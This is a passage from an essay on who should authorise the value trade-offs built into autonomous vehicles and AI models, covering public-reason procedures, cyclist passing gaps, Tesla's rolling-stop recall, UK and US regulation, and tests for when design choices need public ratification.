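This is a version of reflective equilibrium in which the commitments must be ones that reasonable citizens share. Brändle and Schmidt give two main reasons for preferring it to a bargain. The first is that a bargain between rival groups lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it, while people have a lasting reason to keep a rule that fits their own sense of justice. Engineers and companies also need rules that will not change with every election. The second is political autonomy, since citizens can regard such a rule as one they would have made themselves.

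### How much room for a cyclist?

A car that moves away from a cyclist may come closer to something else. Suppose a fleet overtakes cyclists on a road with oncoming traffic, and a wider gap protects the cyclist but endangers the car's one passenger. Leaving aside people in the oncoming cars, these invented figures give the deaths in every 10 billion overtakings:

| Gap | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Total |
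|---|---|---|---|
| 3 feet | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| 5 feet | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 feet | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| 9 feet | 3 | 20 | 23 |

Reasonable citizens probably share at least three relevant commitments: people may use the roads to get around, everyone's life matters equally, and nobody may impose a serious risk on someone else. Taken literally, the third would forbid overtaking, and probably driving. People might therefore revise it to forbid only risks that a person could avoid imposing without much sacrifice.

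Many people would add that whoever brings a fast, heavy machine onto the road should bear more of the danger it creates. On this view, passengers have less claim to shift the danger onto somebody else, even if a cyclist's life is worth no more than theirs. But a passenger too disabled to cycle could reply that she had no safer way to travel.

A system of commitments without this addition supports five feet, which causes the fewest deaths, while one that includes it may support seven. Moving from five feet to seven saves four cyclists but kills six more passengers, so it is an improvement only if a cyclist's death counts more than 1.5 times as much as a passenger's. Nine feet would be best only if a cyclist's death counted more than 10 times as much, and three feet only if it counted less than a sixth as much. It is hard to see how anyone could justify either weight to the people who would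 die as a result.

The procedure therefore rules out gaps of three and nine feet but leaves a choice between five and seven. Germany's 2022 decree on the safety of people outside the car would also exclude three feet, because it requires a cyclist's death to count at least as much as a passenger's, but it would leave open the choice among the other gaps. Waiting behind the cyclist could reduce both risks, but it would take longer, so adding that option would again raise the question of how much time an injury is worth.

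### When people share too little

Brändle and Schmidt accept that a society may share only a few vague commitments. In that case, they would hold autonomous vehicles to roughly the same rules as human drivers, using existing law and ordinary majority votes. Legislators would then need to add only a way to test whether the cars follow those rules and a way to decide who is liable for accidents.

They are not very happy with this solution. Traffic law often relies on human judgement, for instance when drivers must anticipate what others will do, and programmers may struggle to turn such judgement into code. The fallback also wastes an opportunity. Software can apply a rule more consistently than people can, so a society could choose better rules than it could reasonably expect human drivers to follow. Even so, it would be unfair to judge the fallback only against an ideal consensus, since it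 at least starts from rules that elected bodies have already made.

A society could also refuse AVs altogether. Brändle and Schmidt see three possible grounds for refusal if people share little. Citizens might not agree on what level of human driving should be the standard, so nobody could license a car against it. They might be unsure whether automated driving is permissible, and refuse as a precaution. Or they might disagree so deeply about values that any setting would exclude someone. For example, a Kantian might feel unable to ride in cars that follow utilitarian rules, and would be cut off from ordinary life if everyone else came to depend on those cars.

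Even a society whose members share many values could have grounds to refuse automated driving. They might agree on an absolute duty that it violates. Or engineers might be unable to ensure that the cars respect the shared values, because the software learns its behaviour from data and nobody can fully trace how it selects an action.

The precautionary argument seems too strong, because a ban needs a justification too. If the cars would prevent many deaths, the people human drivers killed during a ban would have as good a complaint as anyone the cars endangered. The worry about opaque software is more serious, but a city can measure how much room cars leave cyclists without knowing how the software chooses that distance.

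### Rawls in the software

Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) draws on a different idea of Rawls's. Rawls asked what rules people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be. He argued that they would choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible, a principle known as maximin. Leben applies maximin to each person's chance of surviving a crash.

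*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes, the passenger has a 99% chance of surviving and each pedestrian has a 5% chance. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance and each pedestrian has a 99% chance. The algorithm chooses the option whose lowest chance of survival is higher, so the car brakes. If the lowest chances are equal, the algorithm compares the next lowest, and it chooses at random if all the chances match.

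Braking causes 3.8 expected deaths in this example, and swerving causes about one. Leben argues in defence that any moral rule gives some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. His rule also gives definite answers, such as five feet in the cyclist example, where the greater of the two people's risks is lowest.

Keeling objects that a real car would not have data on how many people were involved, let alone their chances of survival, and that explicit rules of this kind do not fit the way engineers now build driving software. He considers these objections decisive against running such an algorithm in a car, but he thinks a moral theory can still help people judge what a car does, even if its software does not use the theory.

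The larger problem for public reason is that reasonable people can reject maximin. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car braked and a 79% chance if it swerved, so she might well prefer it to swerve. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, use the veil of ignorance in this way to support saving the greater number. Two readings of Rawls therefore support opposite choices in the same case. Brändle and Schmidt don't use the veil, partly because the citizens of a particular society may not accept it as a test of fairness.

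### Filtering opinion through moral theories

Besides using the veil, Savulescu and colleagues tested some of the Moral Machine's results against utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and contractualism, the view that fair rules are those people would agree to under fair conditions. Paulo and Kirchmair later adopted this filtering method.

Respondents preferred to save women over men, but none of the three theories supports this, so Savulescu and colleagues would discard the preference however popular it was. The preference for saving more lives is a strong candidate to shape policy, because utilitarianism and contractualism both support it. The theories disagree about age. Utilitarians would usually favour the young, and contractualists might when the age difference is large, but the German commission's Kantian approach forbids it. Savulescu and colleagues leave that question to further deliberation.

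They dismiss one strict Kantian position, that a rescuer should toss a coin between saving one person and saving five, as "wildly inconsistent with robust global public preferences". They cite a study in which 107 of 109 people chose to save the five, which is good evidence that the position is unpopular. But a person who holds it may still be reasoning well and willing to cooperate fairly, and telling her that two out of three theories conflict with her position does not give her a reason she can accept. The result also depends on which theories the organisers include.

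Savulescu and colleagues say they prefer theories that moral philosophers take seriously to those most popular with the public, although they want some balance between the two. They also have no ready procedure for handling a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject. Their method is more practical than Brändle and Schmidt's but further from public reason, because it can settle a dispute without finding anything that all sides share.

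### Serving a community's ends

*Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, by Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, takes a more thoroughly political approach. They distinguish moral questions, about what I should do about other people's interests, from political questions, about what we should do to achieve our ends with the means we have. In their view, a human driver in an emergency faces a moral question. A legislator writing rules for software faces a political one, and should serve the general ends of the community instead of looking for the correct moral theory.

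On this view, citizens' moral opinions are facts a legislator should consider, but they do not settle what the law should be. A legislator also cannot find the community's ends by adding up individual preferences, because the ends must form a workable set of priorities. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues suggest consensus conferences, in which citizens question experts and think about the public good instead of their private values. They also want all AVs in a territory to follow the same rules, as if they belonged to one fleet.

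They think a parliament could reasonably give priority to pedestrians in most situations, because pedestrians are more vulnerable and anyone may walk one day and ride in a car the next. This is also a sensible argument for leaving cyclists more room, though it is weaker for people who never ride in the cars.

The approach spares legislators an endless debate about moral theory, but the nurse and the parent belong to the same community and rank its ends differently. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues treat finding the community's ranking as mainly an empirical matter. Where members really disagree, there may be no single ranking to find. And if a community clearly put fast travel far above cyclists' lives, a law that served this ranking would count as good politics. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues allow people to criticise such a law as immoral, but not to conclude from this that the legislators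 did their job badly. Public reason would be more useful to a cyclist because it requires legislators to justify the law to her.

### Fair procedures for AI principles

Developers of AI models face a similar problem, because their products affect people who never use them. Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant to write a letter pressing a tenant to leave. The landlord wants an effective letter, the developer wants a satisfied customer, and the tenant has an interest in fair treatment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment, the task of making AI systems act on appropriate values, as a relationship between the system, its user, its developer and society.

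In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that two common goals for AI alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when several people are involved. In the example, an assistant that follows the landlord's intentions ignores the tenant, and it cannot work out from "harmless" how firm a lawful letter may be. Gabriel and Keeling also argue that both goals have the wrong kind of justification, because neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's actions to the people it affects. They propose instead that developers align AI with principles that result from a fair process.

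In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel describes how principles for AI might be chosen. They could come from a global overlapping consensus, a choice behind a veil of ignorance, democratic endorsement, or some combination of these. Ideally, the process would give no party an arbitrary advantage, include everyone willing to cooperate, and produce detailed, lasting principles with few gaps.

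These aims are in tension. Anthropic's public constitution, for example, had broad support but left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. A fair process can also produce a bad rule, as Keeling himself had pointed out about collective judgements. Still, the emphasis on procedure has an advantage over Brändle and Schmidt's approach, because people who can't agree on a principle may still agree on a fair way of choosing one.

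### Who counts as reasonable?

According to *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, a well-accepted liberal principle requires that any compulsory crash rule be one that no member of society could reasonably reject. How many rules meet this requirement depends largely on which objections count as reasonable. Few will if every sincere objection counts, whereas any rule will if everyone who rejects it is considered unreasonable.

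Rawls's test of reasonableness, whether someone is willing to cooperate on fair terms, helps with the clearest cases. A resident who thinks cyclists' lives matter less than his own is not offering fair terms, so his objection can't block a wider gap. A resident who wants cyclists off the road and on separate paths may be reasonable. Harder cases lie in between, such as a driver who says that adults who choose to cycle have accepted the danger. The company should not decide whether he counts as reasonable, because it could use that power to dismiss its critics. It seems safest to exclude only views that deny other people's equal standing, and to answer the rest.

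Brändle and Schmidt limit their procedure to liberal democracies, because no one can find out which political convictions people share unless people can express them freely. The procedure therefore excludes some places where the cars already operate, such as Shenzhen and Dubai, where a survey would be less reliable evidence of what residents would accept.

### Can shared reasons fix a number?

In the cyclist example, people who shared every commitment could still disagree about whether a cyclist's death should count slightly more than a passenger's or twice as much. Brändle and Schmidt recognise that citizens may weigh a shared commitment differently, but they think a rich enough consensus could support precise rules for ordinary driving.

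People can sometimes agree on a case without agreeing on the principle behind it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests using such agreements to guide AI models. A language model would generate difficult cases from principles that people had chosen. When people who started from different principles gave the same answer, developers could treat that answer as a fixed point for later cases. Similarly, the nurse and the parent might both accept a gap of seven feet outside a school, even if they could never agree on a general weight for cyclists' lives.

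Public reason could settle many cases, but probably not the left turn. Shared reasons would rule out both ignoring pedestrians altogether and making everyone travel far longer to avoid a trivial risk. Between those extremes, reasonable people could disagree about whether avoiding the worst junctions, or every left turn, is worth the extra travel time. Public reason narrows the choice, but someone still has to decide how much extra travel time to accept.

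Citizens who disagree about the number could still share reasons to leave the choice to an elected council, which they can vote out. Those who wanted a different number would then have a reason to accept the council's choice. But this works only for numbers within the range that shared reasons allow, and three feet for cyclists is outside that range.

### Who does the reasoning?

A philosopher or an engineer could carry out all four of Brändle and Schmidt's steps alone. The resulting proposal about what other citizens could accept might be very good, but the person who wrote it could not speak for those citizens and could be wrong about what they share. Brändle and Schmidt want researchers to involve the people affected and to inform a wider public debate, which would reduce such errors. Savulescu and colleagues give the final deliberation to a fairly small group of policymakers, experts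 and members of the public, whose recommendations then go through the democratic process.

Public reason is therefore a standard for judging institutions and their decisions, not an institution that can itself make laws. Legislators can use it when they explain a rule, and judges or voters can use it to criticise one. Engineers can also use it by discarding a three-foot gap before anyone outside the company sees the options.

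Suppose the engineers then chose five feet and published reasons that every cyclist and passenger could accept. They would show those people more respect than a company that gave no reasons. But equally good reasons could support seven feet, so the published reasons would not explain why the engineers, rather than the city council, made the choice.

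## Do existing laws and regulators already authorise engineers' choices?

Elected bodies decided how much danger to allow on the roads long before driving software existed. Legislatures set speed limits, permit some manoeuvres and forbid others, and make careless drivers pay for the injuries they cause. Government agencies can force manufacturers to repair unsafe cars. Engineers whose cars follow all these rules could argue that the public has already authorised how the cars drive, so no further approval is needed.

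The argument works well for the bare decision to turn left. Traffic law in most US states lets a driver turn across oncoming traffic if she yields to any vehicle close enough to be an "immediate hazard", and nobody expects her to consult residents first. A city that considers the turn too dangerous at some junction can put up a sign forbidding it. A company whose cars turn left where no sign forbids it is using a permission that every driver has.

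### Driving as a social contract

A team from Ford and Stanford University makes the fullest case of this kind. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the traffic code, and the court decisions and legal principles around it, as a social contract for driving. They think that legislators and judges have refined this contract until it reflects the balance between safety and mobility that society wants. Developers only have to translate it into engineering requirements, with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". They propose four principles:

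1. The car owes a duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person in order to help another.
2. It may break a traffic rule if it has no lawful way to avoid an imminent collision, if obeying would cause greater harm, and if it breaches no duty to anyone else.
3. Otherwise it obeys explicit rules, such as speed limits, even where human drivers routinely ignore them.
4. Where a rule calls for judgement, with words such as "practicable", it may choose a manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, provided the risk is not unreasonable.

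The second principle rests on the necessity defence. In a 1987 case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Courts have also clarified particular rules. In 2016 Texas's highest criminal court said a driver may stray from her lane to avoid a fallen branch or a wandering cyclist.

D'Amato and colleagues apply the principles to a pedestrian who steps in front of a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the car cannot stop in time and the other lane is empty, it should cross the line to avoid her. If another vehicle is coming, the car should stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit her, because swerving would endanger someone uninvolved. By the same reasoning, in the case that German law left open, with five pedestrians ahead and a sixth to one side,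 the car would brake and not swerve into the sixth.

This approach has a democratic advantage. If every car in a fleet obeys the traffic code, legislators can change how the whole fleet drives by changing the code. They have never had that much control over human drivers. D'Amato and colleagues say that engineers who think a rule is pointless should take it up with regulators rather than choose for themselves which laws to follow. The framework that Suryana and colleagues drew from expert interviews is more permissive and would let a car cross solid lines to pass a slow cyclist whenever that was fully safe.

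But existing law does not dictate all four principles. A jury that hears a necessity defence normally weighs the harm the driver avoided against the harm she caused. D'Amato and colleagues drop that weighing by adopting what they call a strict interpretation of the duty of care, and they count any collision, however minor, as harm. Their car would hit the pedestrian rather than swerve and risk scraping the door of an oncoming car, though a jury might well forgive a human driver for the scrape. The strict reading has the merit of keeping engineers from calculating whose life is worth more, but engineers chose it.

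### How close is "reasonable and prudent"?

The same team admits that turning law into software is "far from trivial". The model code on which US states base their traffic laws forbids drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", and a car needs a distance. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed *v* when the one in front brakes at rate *a*. The automated car behind starts braking *t* seconds later, at a rate *b* that is no higher than *a*. It avoids a collision if the gap was at least

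*vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *v*²/2*a*.

At 45 mph, which is 66 feet per second, with a delay of half a second and a car in front that brakes at 26 feet per second squared, the gap depends on how hard the engineers plan for their own car to brake:

| Planned braking (feet per second squared) | Gap needed (feet) |
|---|---|
| 26 | 33 |
| 20 | 58 |
| 13 | 117 |

A car that plans to brake as hard as it can needs only a short gap, but it has no margin on a wet road, and the car behind may hit it. A long gap protects everyone but takes up more of the road. Driving instructors often teach people to stay at least two seconds behind, which is 132 feet at 45 mph, because people react slowly. Software can react faster, and the phrase "reasonable and prudent" doesn't determine how much of that gain should go to safety and how much to fitting more cars on the road.

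D'Amato and colleagues draw an "envelope" around the car, the minimum distance it must keep from each road user. The distance depends on speed, weather, whether the other person is in a vehicle or on foot, and what other people can reasonably be expected to do. They write that a well-designed planner would never intrude on the envelope as long as others behave "within the planner's definition of reasonable". Whoever writes that definition decides how far the car guards against a child running out from behind a van. Assuming the worst of everyone would slow the car down and could leave it fewer ways to escape a collision.

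Courts can supply some missing numbers. A Florida court has held that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb justifies a police stop. But few traffic violations reach an appeals court, as D'Amato and colleagues point out, and a state court's ruling applies only in that state. Juries are a more democratic source of answers, because ordinary citizens decide whether a driver or a manufacturer took reasonable care. But each jury considers one collision, usually with one injured person in front of it. Juries in Dallas and Houston could disagree about the same following distance, and if the company settled both claims, no jury would rule on it.

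### Tesla's rolling stops

Stop signs leave much less room for interpretation, but Tesla's engineers let cars roll through them. On October 20, 2020, the company released software with a "rolling stop" function to a small group of customers testing its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving Beta. The cars still needed an attentive driver, but the software controlled whether they stopped.

The report that the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency responsible for vehicle safety, gives the details. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could roll through an intersection only if it met all seven of these conditions:

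- The function was switched on in the driver's settings.
- Every road into the intersection had a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

The list amounts to a small traffic law, and no legislature had seen its numbers. The 5.6 mph limit is almost exactly 9 kilometres an hour, which suggests that someone chose a round metric figure.

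Tesla met NHTSA officials twice in January 2022 and decided on January 20 to disable the function through a software update. The recall covered 53,822 cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022).

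Musk may have been right that a car creeping through an empty intersection endangers nobody, but the car's own software had to judge whether the intersection was empty. Uber's software in Tempe had detected a pedestrian without recognising that she was crossing. A full stop gives the car or its driver another moment to detect what the software missed. Engineers who were sure that the rule was needlessly strict could have asked legislators to relax it. Idaho relaxed its rule for cyclists in 1982, allowing them to treat a stop sign as a give-way sign.

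Existing law worked reasonably well here because the rule was clear and an agency with the power to act on a breach got the function removed, although this took 15 months. If the cars had instead stopped completely and then pulled out into a gap that was slightly too small, there would have been no obvious equivalent to the recall.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Parliament has tried to set a standard for automated driving as a whole. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on May 20, 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle for use without a human driver monitoring it only if it can travel safely and legally. In judging that, the minister must consider a statement of safety principles. The government has to write these principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great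 Britain will be safer with them than without them.

The government published a draft statement in June 2026 for a consultation that closed on September 9. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the final version will go before Parliament for approval in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary correspondence, gives late 2027 as the date for the full system. So in late 2026 Parliament had set the standard but not yet approved the principles that would explain it.

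This is a more direct line of authority than Germany's, where a manufacturer's declaration can replace an official test. Elected representatives chose the standard and will vote on the principles. A minister who answers to those representatives authorises each vehicle and must report every year on how the vehicles perform. Anyone could answer the consultation, and the government said that respondents did not need technical expertise.

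The Law Commissions, two official law-reform bodies, asked whether the standard should require AVs to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through her own fault, or safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed only that AVs should be safer than human drivers in general, so the commissions recommended that a minister publish the standard. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

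The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is the legal benchmark for judging human drivers. But the UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that "no clear definition" of the phrase emerged when the government asked for evidence. Members of the public in six workshops found it somewhat ambiguous. They could describe careful driving, for instance as anticipating hazards, but they did not express it in statistics.

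The draft contains ten principles and no numerical targets. The government considered requiring fleets to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that early fleets would produce too little data to test this. A rough calculation supports that decision. If human drivers killed one person every 200 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was doing better. A thousand cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 12 years to cover that distance.

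Officials can judge behaviour sooner. Driving examiners judge whether a driver is careful without measuring it in feet and seconds, and British testing agencies have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact benchmark, a driver good enough to begin training as an examiner. Judgements by public servants are more independent than a company's own, but an examiner only decides who passes. A fleet that gives cyclists five feet and one that gives them seven would probably both pass, as would a fleet that makes every left turn and one that avoids the worst junctions, so the company would still choose between these behaviours.

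A public body can set a specific number when it wants to. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018) describes how the Law Commission of England and Wales raised the possibility in 2018 of letting automated vehicles sometimes exceed the speed limit. The Commission suggested a margin like the one police allow human drivers, 10% plus 2 mph, which would permit 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. This would have turned an officer's discretion not to prosecute into permission for whole fleets to speed. The 2026 draft requires the vehicles to comply with speed limits, so an engineer who programs them to do so can point to a public decision.

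The draft is less clear about who may bear extra risk. In its explanation, the UK government writes that making roads safer should not put any group of road users at greater risk. The principle itself only requires vehicles to avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. A rule that reduced deaths overall but made solitary pedestrians slightly less safe would contradict the explanation but might still satisfy the principle. If Parliament approves the current wording, officials and companies will have to work out what counts as disproportionate.

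### Which public is entitled to decide?

The British government rejected a stricter standard than "competent and careful" partly because a draft United Nations regulation uses the same phrase, and a stricter British rule would have placed extra requirements on developers selling in several countries. A shared standard makes safe technology cheaper and helps it spread. But it also meant that people who told the government the standard was too low were arguing against an agreement among many countries' regulators as well as their own minister.

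In the United States, by contrast, the federal government regulates vehicles, while states license drivers and write the traffic code. Driving software is both part of the vehicle and the driver, so it falls under both federal and state responsibilities. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to revise federal standards that assume a human driver, such as those on gear displays, windscreen wipers and lights. Such revisions make it easier to sell a car with no steering wheel, but they don't specify how large a gap in traffic the car needs before it turns.

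Texas has put the decision at state level. In 2017 it barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles. A 2025 law added a permit system, which began operating in 2026, and companies now need state approval to carry passengers or goods without a human driver. To get it, a company must certify, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic laws. The state can suspend a company whose cars endanger the public.

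Residents of a Texas city can therefore have a complaint that no local body has the power to act on. In November 2025 Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times that school year. It asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined, and recalled its software the following month.

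It is unclear who has the legal power to regulate driverless rideshare vehicles in Minneapolis. On October 1, 2026, the city council passed an ordinance that would have required every such vehicle to carry a human safety monitor from October 2027, with a driving licence and pay of at least the minimum wage. Supporters cited safety, but their main argument was that driverless cars could put thousands of rideshare drivers out of work, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026).

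Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance, calling it a "back door ban" that would provoke the state into overriding the city. On October 15 the council voted 7–5 to overturn the veto, two votes short of the nine needed. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026) reported that supporters promised to try again and that neighbouring St. Paul ordered a study of possible rules.

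Both sides had democratic credentials, since the same city had elected the mayor and the council. That spring, Minnesota legislators from both parties had agreed that the state needed rules, but they could not agree on any. The City of Minneapolis had opposed a state bill that would have stopped every municipality from regulating the vehicles. At the time of the vote, Waymo was still testing in the city with people behind the wheel and had no paying passengers. If it removed the drivers under the existing law, the lack of a prohibition would not mean that Minnesotans had agreed to it.

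Each level of government has a reasonable claim to set the rules for automated cars. City residents encounter the cars every day and know which junctions are dangerous. But people from outside also drive through the city, and a company that faced different rules in every suburb might serve none of them. Software makes local variation easier, because a car that already follows local speed limits could also follow a local rule on left turns. A constitution or state law usually settles which government prevails if they disagree. Such laws were rarely written with automated cars in mind, so a city that loses can accept that the state has final authority and still think the wrong people made the decision.

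China avoids much of this conflict. Its industry ministry has drawn up a mandatory national standard for the safety of automated driving systems, and Chinese law forbids companies to make or sell products that fail a mandatory standard. Such a standard can bind every manufacturer in every city and be far more precise than a word like "careful". But a resident of Shenzhen who thinks it demands too little cannot vote out the people who wrote it. Even though the manufacturer has the state's permission, the resident is still owed an explanation of what entitled the state to give it.

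### Can regulators fill the gaps later?

Legislators can't foresee every setting that will matter, so perhaps they should let companies go ahead and rely on regulators to correct what goes wrong. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out that nobody knows what harm a technology will do while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time people find out, it is expensive to change. Software eases this problem considerably. Tesla, for example, could remove rolling stops from more than 50,000 cars without bringing any of them into a garage.

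Waiting also means more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. The UK consultation cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Suppose a fleet prevents 100 injuries a year that human drivers would have caused, while one bad setting causes 10 new ones. Keeping the cars off the road for a year to look for that setting would result in 90 more injuries than letting them drive with it.

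California's experience with Waymo in 2026 shows the strengths and weaknesses of correcting problems later. Waymo first halted freeway driving that year in May, after several of its cars drove into construction zones. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, and in late July it resumed freeway driving. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on November 5 three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

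On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that a spokesman called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the danger to construction workers. Before the cars may return, Waymo must show that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In mid-November the DMV had set no date for their return. Waymo said an incident on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions.

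The DMV acted within a week, under powers granted by an elected legislature, and before the November incidents had hurt anyone. It also let the company keep operating on city streets, so the public kept most of the benefit of the cars. A regulator can restrict a fleet without banning it, an option that the calculation with 90 injuries left out. But for more than three months, road workers had depended on a first correction that did not fully work. They had not chosen to test it, and a good average safety record would have done little for a worker hit by one of the cars.

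In response to California's order, Waymo stopped driving on freeways in all five areas where it had offered the service, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). That was probably prudent, since the cars use similar software everywhere, but it meant that passengers in Texas lost a service because of a decision by California officials.

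Regulators can correct problems later only if they find out about them, which took a second crash in the case of the 737 MAX. In August 2023, a California agency let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, expand its robotaxi service in San Francisco over the city's objections. Two months later, a human driver there knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks after the crash, another state agency, the DMV, suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

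A car among traffic cones is easy to recognise as a mistake, but injuries from left turns would be scattered over many junctions and months, and each would look like an ordinary accident. Regulators could see the pattern only if companies reported how far their cars drove, how often they turned left and what happened when they did. California moved towards this in April 2026 with rules that include broader data reporting (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). But no statute gives the DMV a rate for trading travel time against injuries.

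## Which design decisions need ratification, and what does it leave to engineers?

A regulator can order a fleet off the freeways, but it could not approve every setting in the fleet's software. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software has 2,000 settings that affect other road users and that engineers revise a quarter of them each year. Having a panel of 12 residents spend two days on each revision would take 12,000 person-days a year. Most of that time would go to details that nobody outside the company has an opinion about. The public therefore needs a way to identify the choices engineers should not make alone.

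Three design choices show how the possible tests differ: the material of a robotaxi's wheel bolts, the gap it leaves when overtaking a cyclist, and the values a company trains an AI model to follow.

### Who is affected, and who can leave?

The simplest test gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects. Under this test, the public gets a say in all three choices, because even a broken bolt can send a wheel into someone on the pavement. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the test, taken seriously, covers everyone whom a decision might affect, and so would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. That makes it a poor way to choose the few decisions that deserve the public's time.

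It may still show who deserves a hearing. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that developers should listen to the people their systems affect even if this does not improve the result, because listening is part of treating them as equals. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make people think it was fairer, but letting the group discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that the groups may have found the division hard to improve. A feeling of fairness also does not make a decision legitimate. But a hearing is much easier to arrange than a vote, so a company could offer one on far more of its choices.

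A narrower test requires approval only where a decision coerces people. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) imagine an AI assistant that will not buy meat because of the values its developer gave it. The assistant may restrict what its user can do without issuing a command, just as a car with a built-in speed limit makes its driver go slower. If so, the people who chose the values are coercing the user through the machine, but only if the user can't easily buy meat some other way. A supermarket that sells only vegan food coerces nobody while there is another shop nearby. If one assistant became the standard way to shop, its developer's values would be much harder to avoid.

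This suggests that competition between differently trained models could make approval unnecessary for the people who use them, but it does little for anyone else. A landlord who wants to send a tenant a harsh letter can switch to whichever assistant writes the harshest one, and the tenant has no say in that choice.

The cyclist is in the tenant's position. She can avoid the cars only by giving up the roads they use, so her complaint has more to do with exit than with coercion. Nobody is coercing her in the ordinary sense, since she may ride as before. Exit is a matter of degree. If robotaxis used one street, she could take the next, but a citywide fleet would leave her no such option.

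### What is at stake, and would people disagree?

Himmelreich's test is whether a decision affects basic goods, such as safety. The decision about the cyclist's gap clearly does, and so do decisions about some of an AI model's values. The values behind a model's advice to landlords can affect whether a tenant keeps her home, whereas its style of humor affects nothing so important.

The wheel bolt passes this test too, because people die when wheels come off, but it would be absurd to hold a vote on its alloy. Suppose two alloys are both strong enough, and one is lighter while the other resists rust. Everyone on the street wants the wheel to stay on but has no stake in which alloy is used, so they can leave that choice to engineers.

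The choice of bolt would need ratification if the cheaper alloy saved $10 per car and caused one extra death for every million cars. The company would then save $10 million for each extra death, and people who accepted both figures could disagree about whether that was worth it. The need for ratification therefore depends on the trade-off, not the component. For most bolts, a general safety standard already sets the required strength, and an engineer who meets it needs no further permission.

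### Disagreements that cannot wait

Sand (2026) argues in *Where to Political Philosophy of Technology?* that a political decision is needed when people reasonably disagree about an urgent matter. People live with many other reasonable disagreements without asking anyone to settle them. Sand starts from the philosopher Charles Larmore's distinction between having a reason to do something and having a reason to demand it of others. Someone can have excellent reasons to eat less meat without being entitled to make her neighbours do so. If the neighbours reasonably disagree, moral argument alone does not establish what rules everyone should live under.

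Sand adds that some of these disagreements can stay open. When he and his wife disagree about their child's upbringing, they can return to the subject later, and if they choose a disappointing school, they can move the child to another. A couple choosing between two films has less time, because if they argue too long they will miss both. Sand thinks many technological choices are urgent in this way and far more serious. His examples include climate change, editing genes that people pass on to their children, and superintelligent technology. A society that waits for everyone to agree about these may lose the chance to choose.

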